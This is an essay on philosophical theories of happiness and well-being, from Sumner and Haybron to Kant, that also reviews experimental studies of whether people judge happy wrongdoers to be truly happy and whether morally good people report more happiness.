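Sumner's test for theories of well-being comes from his book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), which also separates well-being from happiness. For Sumner, a happy person is satisfied with her life, and this satisfaction is partly a feeling and partly a judgement that her life meets her standards. Well-being is authentic happiness, which requires that she know the relevant facts about her life and that the standards be her own, not ones taught to her by a domineering husband, for example. The retired man whose oldest friend is emptying his pension fund is happy on this account, but he lacks well-being insofar as his satisfaction depends on his ignorance.

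The American philosopher Daniel Haybron draws the same line in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011). He adds that calling someone happy in the sense of well-being is a value judgement. Two historians could agree about everything Genghis Khan felt and still disagree about whether he had a happy life, because one thinks people benefit from getting what they want and the other thinks a life of evildoing is a poor one. Haybron thinks many disputes about happiness are merely verbal. A critic may object that life satisfaction can't be happiness because knowledge matters too, but they don't disagree if the psychologist only meant a state of mind.

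Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. On objective-list theories, some things benefit people whatever they feel or want. Kant's claim that we can learn only from experience what makes us happy is very plausible if well-being is pleasure or satisfied desire. It is less plausible if an objective-list theory is true, because philosophers defend such lists mainly by argument.

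Lovett and Riedener (2024), in *The good life as the life in touch with the good*, hold that a life goes well for someone when it is in contact with things that are good in themselves. On their view Clara, the sixty-year-old violinist, can benefit from playing even if gardening would make her more contented. If justice is good in itself, Marta may benefit from returning her dead friend's money. But the justice of returning it would still come first, as Prichard insisted.

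Paul Bloomfield connects morality and happiness more closely, arguing that nobody can be happy without self-respect or have self-respect without being moral. Marta's philosopher needs this kind of argument, but it depends on what self-respect is. If it is a feeling, plenty of swindlers have it. If it means valuing oneself as one ought to, a swindler may well lack it without noticing, but then the argument is about well-being rather than a state of mind.

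Haybron's own theory of well-being is less concerned with morality. Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*, bases well-being on the fulfilment of our natures, and especially of the self. Fulfilling the self consists partly in being authentically happy. He calls this account eudaimonistic, but it describes what benefits people, not what makes actions right. Experience also plays a large part in it, since a shy man in sales may need ten years to discover that the work doesn't suit him.

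### Feelings, moods and judgements

Philosophers who take happiness to be a state of mind disagree about which state it is. They would disagree, for example, about Ruth, who takes no pleasure in what she has achieved, and her brother Tom, whose medicine keeps him cheerful. Hedonists define happiness as the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, so for them, as on Kant's account in Theorem II, Tom is happy and Ruth is not. Life-satisfaction theorists define it as a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole, so for them Ruth is happy if she approves of hers, and Tom is not.

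Haybron prefers a third theory, that happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, including moods and tendencies she may not feel at the moment. He describes a deeply distressed woman who keeps so busy that her days are mostly pleasant, but who breaks down in tears in quiet moments. A hedonist might have to count her as happy, but Haybron doesn't. Tom may be like her if the medicine only covers up his grief.

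The life-satisfaction theory is psychological, but it takes account of what a person thinks worthwhile. To be satisfied with her life, Ruth has to compare it with what she cares about: the farm, her daughters and the orchard. A painter may affirm a miserable life because she cares more about her paintings than about her moods. So a theory can treat happiness as a state of mind without assuming, as Kant seems to in Theorem II, that people seek only agreeable feelings.

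Ruth's satisfaction depends on what she thinks matters, whether or not she is right. A slave trader who is proud of his business can also be satisfied with his life, and a psychologist can report this without sharing his values. So on this theory, morality affects a person's happiness mainly through their own opinions and the consequences they care about. Cheating will make an honest woman less satisfied because she disapproves of it, much as Kant had said of the pangs of conscience.

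Haybron's main objection to the life-satisfaction theory resembles Kant's argument of 1785 that nobody can say definitely what happiness consists in. People have no way of adding up the many things they value, and they have to decide how good a life must be to count as good enough. Someone might reasonably rate the same life four or seven out of ten. A cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis, because he now looks at it with gratitude, and still think he is worse off. Kant thought the difficulty came from our ignorance of what would please us. If Haybron is right, the difficulty would remain even if we knew everything that would happen to us and how we would feel about it, because our values do not determine where we should set the standard.

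Heathwood (2020) defends a desire theory of happiness, which is closer to Kant's definition of 1781. He thinks Wayne Davis's is the best of the earlier desire theories. On Davis's theory, happiness depends on whether people's desires are satisfied as far as they can tell. Kraut's deceived man, who believes that his friends love him, would be happy on such a theory but not on Kant's definition, because he wants real friends and does not have them.

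The choice of theory also affects what surveys seem to show. In a worldwide study from 2010, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, household income had a correlation of 0.44 with how people rated their lives, but only 0.17 with positive feelings. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) On average, richer people think considerably better of their lives but are in only slightly better moods. These averages are compatible with Kant's warning that wealth may bring worry, since many rich people could still be worried.

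### How readers judge a happy wrongdoer

Haybron thinks the ordinary notion of happiness is "something of a mess". In *What do we want from a theory of happiness?* (2003), he denies that analysing the concept can settle which theory is right, though he wants theories to respect the practical interests that lead ordinary people to talk about happiness. Psychologists and philosophers have since tested whether the ordinary concept is purely psychological.

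Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017), in *True Happiness*, wrote short stories about people with the same feelings but different morals. In one story, Sarah, a nurse in a children's hospital, feels good almost every day, is rarely sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version she feels this way because she helps the sick children by giving them vitamins that taste like sweets, and in the other because she is poisoning them. Readers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Sarah is happy. The researchers excluded anyone who denied that the character felt good, rarely felt bad and was satisfied with life.

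Among readers who saw only one version of a story, the 269 whose answers the researchers analysed gave the good characters an average rating of 6.34 and the bad ones 5.44. Another 184 read both versions, so they could see that only the morals differed, and their averages were 6.48 and 5.63. Both gaps are medium-sized, at 0.66 and 0.55 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far ratings spread around their average). Specialists in research on happiness showed the same pattern.

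To test whether readers were only reluctant to grant something good to a bad person, the researchers showed some people a short lecture on studies linking happiness with selfishness and poor health, and showed others a lecture on the benefits of happiness. The first lecture made people think less of happiness, but it did not measurably reduce the effect of morality on their ratings. Among 203 other readers, some rated whether the character "feels good" instead of whether he or she is happy. The good and bad characters scored almost the same for feeling good (6.60 and 6.57), but the good character scored higher for being happy (6.59 and 5.87).

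Another experiment with 400 people compared moral differences with differences in fortune, such as being rich or poor, or having a comfortable or terrible job. Some readers learned how the characters felt, and others had to guess.

| Difference between the characters | Did readers learn that the character felt good and was satisfied? | Average for the good life | Average for the bad life |
|---|---|---|---|
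| Moral | No | 4.65 | 2.20 |
| Moral | Yes | 6.29 | 4.93 |
| Fortune | No | 5.76 | 2.57 |
| Fortune | Yes | 6.49 | 6.20 |

When readers had to guess, they assumed that poor people were unhappy, but they largely dropped this assumption once they learned the poor characters felt good. With the wrongdoers, the gap only shrank, from 2.45 points to 1.36. Phillips and colleagues conclude that moral value is one of people's criteria for applying the word "happy".

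Phillips and colleagues suggest that happiness may be a "dual character" concept, like "scientist". A professor who runs experiments but does not care about the truth is a scientist in one sense, but in another sense is not *truly* one. Similarly, the woman who poisons children might be happy but not truly happy. One result doesn't fit the simplest version of this idea. Readers gave a violent white supremacist a higher average happiness rating (5.74) than a shallow liar who used people to get ahead (5.23). Phillips and colleagues suggest that the relevant value may be something like having a meaningful life. If so, readers were not judging whether the character was morally good.

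### Hidden distress

In their working paper *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) replied that the bad characters in the main experiment scored well above the middle of the scale. Readers thought the poisoner was a little less happy than the kind nurse, but still happy. Their judgment is far from the view of Plato and Foot that happiness in the deepest sense excludes wickedness. The reply does not cover all the data, because the bad characters in the experiment with the lectures averaged 3.88, slightly below the midpoint.

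Averages can also hide disagreement. When Kneer and Haybron re-examined the answers of the people who had read both versions, they found that 67% had rated the good and the bad character the same. The whole effect came from the other third.

About 80% of readers thought the murderous nurse was as happy as the kind one. Only about 60% said the same of a janitor who steals from pupils' lockers to buy alcohol, and 50% of an uncle who abuses his niece. If wickedness itself lowered the ratings, the nurse's should have fallen far more than the janitor's. Readers had inferred troubled minds that the stories did not mention. In their comments, they called the uncle sick or deluded and suspected the janitor of being an unhappy alcoholic.

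Phillips and colleagues had collected and sorted these comments. About 48% of the explanations for differing ratings appealed to differences in what the characters felt, and only 22% said that morality was directly relevant. The researchers had tried to exclude readers who doubted the characters' good feelings. When they put those readers back in, the effect of morality was considerably stronger, as one would expect if such doubts account for much of it.

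The strongest evidence for Phillips and colleagues is that readers thought the wrongdoers felt as good as the others but were less happy. Kneer and Haybron can answer that someone may feel good most of the time and still be in a bad emotional condition, like the woman who keeps busy to avoid crying. If ordinary people have something like Haybron's theory in mind, asking whether a character "feels good" does not fully test whether they think he has a happy state of mind. This answer is less convincing because it comes from the theory's chief defender, but the readers' comments support it independently.

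Kneer and Haybron then looked for wrongdoers whom readers would not suspect of hidden distress, and chose people who mistreat outsiders with the approval of their own society. In the working paper they tried two such stories on 164 people, and about four in five rated the good and the bad character as equally happy. A separate published study, *The folk concept of the good life* (Kneer and Haybron 2024), tested those two stories and a new one about businessmen on 283 Americans. In one story, Simon owns a plantation in the American South in the early 1800s, where his slaves live in harsh conditions and often suffer cruel treatment. He pays little attention to their fate. He has a close family and interesting hobbies, is cheerful and untroubled, and sleeps well. Bernard, a doctor in the same region, has a similar life but cures people. The other stories contrasted a ruthless warrior with a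 merciful trader, and a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country with a more decent one.

Readers in the published study rated the bad men about two standard deviations lower than the good ones for moral character, but only 0.36 lower for happiness. Roughly three-quarters of readers gave both men the same happiness rating, so a minority again produced the difference. Kneer and Haybron had also asked the 164 people in the working paper directly how they use the word "happy", and about four in five said that when they call Mary happy, they mean only that she has a positive state of mind.

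These stories are better than those of Phillips and colleagues, because they give readers less reason to suspect that the wrongdoer is secretly miserable. But they are not perfectly matched. Simon, the slaveholder, "takes great pleasure in everyday activities", whereas Bernard "takes pleasure in many everyday activities", so Simon may seem to enjoy himself slightly more. This difference could hide part of a moral effect, but hardly a large one, since most readers gave the two men identical ratings.

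Most American speakers of English seem to use "is happy" for a state of mind, though a substantial minority sometimes mean more by it. This is how von Wright thought the word worked, and it counts against Foot if she was relying on common usage. But if Foot was right that the farm boy who refused to join the SS would have gained nothing worth calling happiness by going home, she could keep her claim and use another word. Common usage wouldn't settle whether she was right, just as a survey finding that most people call painless tumours harmless wouldn't settle whether they are.

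### Doing well and having a good life

Marta's philosopher may be unmoved, since her claim that dishonesty makes a life worse is about well-being. Kneer and Haybron tested this too, by asking whether each man was "doing well" and whether he "leads a good life". Readers rated the slaveholder and the other wrongdoers only 0.43 standard deviations lower on doing well, and most again rated the two men alike. On leading a good life the gap was 1.02 standard deviations, and about two-thirds of readers rated the wrongdoer's life as less good.

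If "doing well" expresses the ordinary idea of well-being, most of these readers thought slavery was terrible but did the slaveholder no harm. They rated the wrongdoers' lives at about the midpoint of the scale for goodness but their moral character near the bottom, so they did not use "good life" simply to mean a morally good life either. Kneer and Haybron think that when people speak of a good life, they consider everything that matters, including how moral a person is and how well things go for him.

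This poses a problem for a common argument for eudaimonism. A philosopher argues that nobody would say a mafia boss led a good life, so his crimes were bad *for him*. But if "good life" covers morality, people may refuse to apply it to the mafia boss only because he was wicked. The philosopher needs evidence that people think he was badly off, and the ratings for "doing well" suggest that most people don't.

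Readers who separate doing well from being good, and who think a good life includes both, resemble Kant, whose highest good is virtue together with happiness. Kneer and Haybron write that philosophers have neglected this broader idea of a good life, and they mention Kant as perhaps the most notable historical exception. The resemblance is only partial, because Kant also thought that happiness should be in proportion to virtue, and the readers were not asked whether Simon deserved his happiness.

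In *Happiness and well-being* (2024), Kneer and Haybron had already studied how far such judgements depend on circumstances outside a character's mind. Readers' use of "happy", "doing well" and "good life" depended far more on the character's state of mind than on anything else. But "doing well" and "good life" also responded to facts unknown to the character, such as a betrayal, whereas "happy" tended not to. So ordinary speakers seem to agree with von Wright that Kraut's deceived man is happy, and that the deception is nevertheless bad for him.

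All the readers in the published study of wrongdoers were Americans, and Kneer and Haybron warn that phrases like "good life" may not mean the same thing in other languages. Even "happy" is hard to translate. Kant wrote about *Glückseligkeit*, a word he connected with luck, and American ratings of Simon are poor evidence of how a German reader in 1788 would have judged him.

### Whether moral people report more happiness

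Even if happiness and morality are separate concepts, moral people might be happier in practice. Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025) investigated this in *Are moral people happier?*, using other people's judgments of a person's moral character instead of the person's own. In their first study, 221 students in one American sample and 286 in another reported their well-being, and friends, relatives and partners rated their moral character. In the second, 711 Chinese employees reported their well-being and rated their co-workers' character. In the third, Americans named some of the most moral, least moral and morally average people they knew, and the researchers surveyed 281 of those named.

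People with better moral reputations generally reported greater happiness and more meaning in their lives. The result held up when the researchers allowed for religiosity and for how much the raters liked the person. The second check matters because we easily think well of cheerful people. In *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?*, her Psyche article about the research, Sun adds that the link with happiness appeared in only one of the two student samples, although the link with meaning was more consistent.

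Finding the same pattern in the United States and China is good evidence that it does not depend on one culture's ideas about happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the French may report less happiness than Americans only because they describe things less positively. That problem matters less here because the researchers compared Chinese employees with other Chinese employees and Americans with other Americans. But each group is a small part of its country's population, and people willing to complete a survey after someone has named them may differ from those who ignore it.

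Sun says the studies don't show that becoming more moral would make anyone happier. Moral people may be happier because others treat them better. Or unhappy people may behave worse because they are too preoccupied with their own distress to care much about others. Kant expected something like this, which is why he thought we have an indirect duty to look after our own happiness.

*Prospective associations between strengths of moral character and health* followed 1,209 employees of a large American company. People who lived by high moral standards had 21% to 51% lower odds of later depression, depending on the aspect of character measured. The links with self-rated mental health were small, with coefficients between 0.048 and 0.118. Since the researchers measured character first, later depression could not have influenced the character ratings. But a third factor, such as a secure childhood,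 could make people both kinder and less prone to depression.

Other findings give less support to a link between morality and well-being. In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson studied 458 people and separated the part of each person's moral character that the person and their acquaintances agreed on from the parts that only one side saw. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, people whom both sides saw as moral were more generous in an economic game and won more respect, but they did not necessarily have greater overall well-being. The agreed part is probably the best available measure of whether people are good, so this result counts against the simple view that good people are happier because they are good. Taher and colleagues also note that some studies link engagement with morality to better well-being,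 while others have found the opposite.

A correlation may also imply less than readers expect. If character and happiness had a correlation of 0.3 and each followed a bell curve, about 60 in every 100 people of above-average character would be happier than average, and the other 40 would be less happy. Someone who wanted to be happy would have a reason to cultivate honesty, but it would be the same kind of reason she has to be frugal and polite, which Kant called a counsel of prudence. He could accept all these findings, and even a perfect correlation, since he held that universal agreement about what pleases people would still be contingent.

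An Aristotelian need not be troubled by the findings either, because the researchers asked people how they felt and what they thought of their lives. Even a perfectly reliable survey of that kind would leave open whether a contented wrongdoer is living well. *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* makes the related point that surveys can refine the idea of happiness we already have but cannot replace it. Researchers had to decide that happiness includes pleasant feelings and satisfaction before they could write the questions. We learn the word from other people, but we could not learn from a questionnaire which questions are about happiness unless we already had some idea of what it is.

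Studies of reputation also miss the case that interested Kant most. If Marta kept the deposit, nobody would know. Her neighbours would still rate her as honest, and if she felt no guilt, she might still report being happy. Sun and her colleagues would then count her as both moral and happy.
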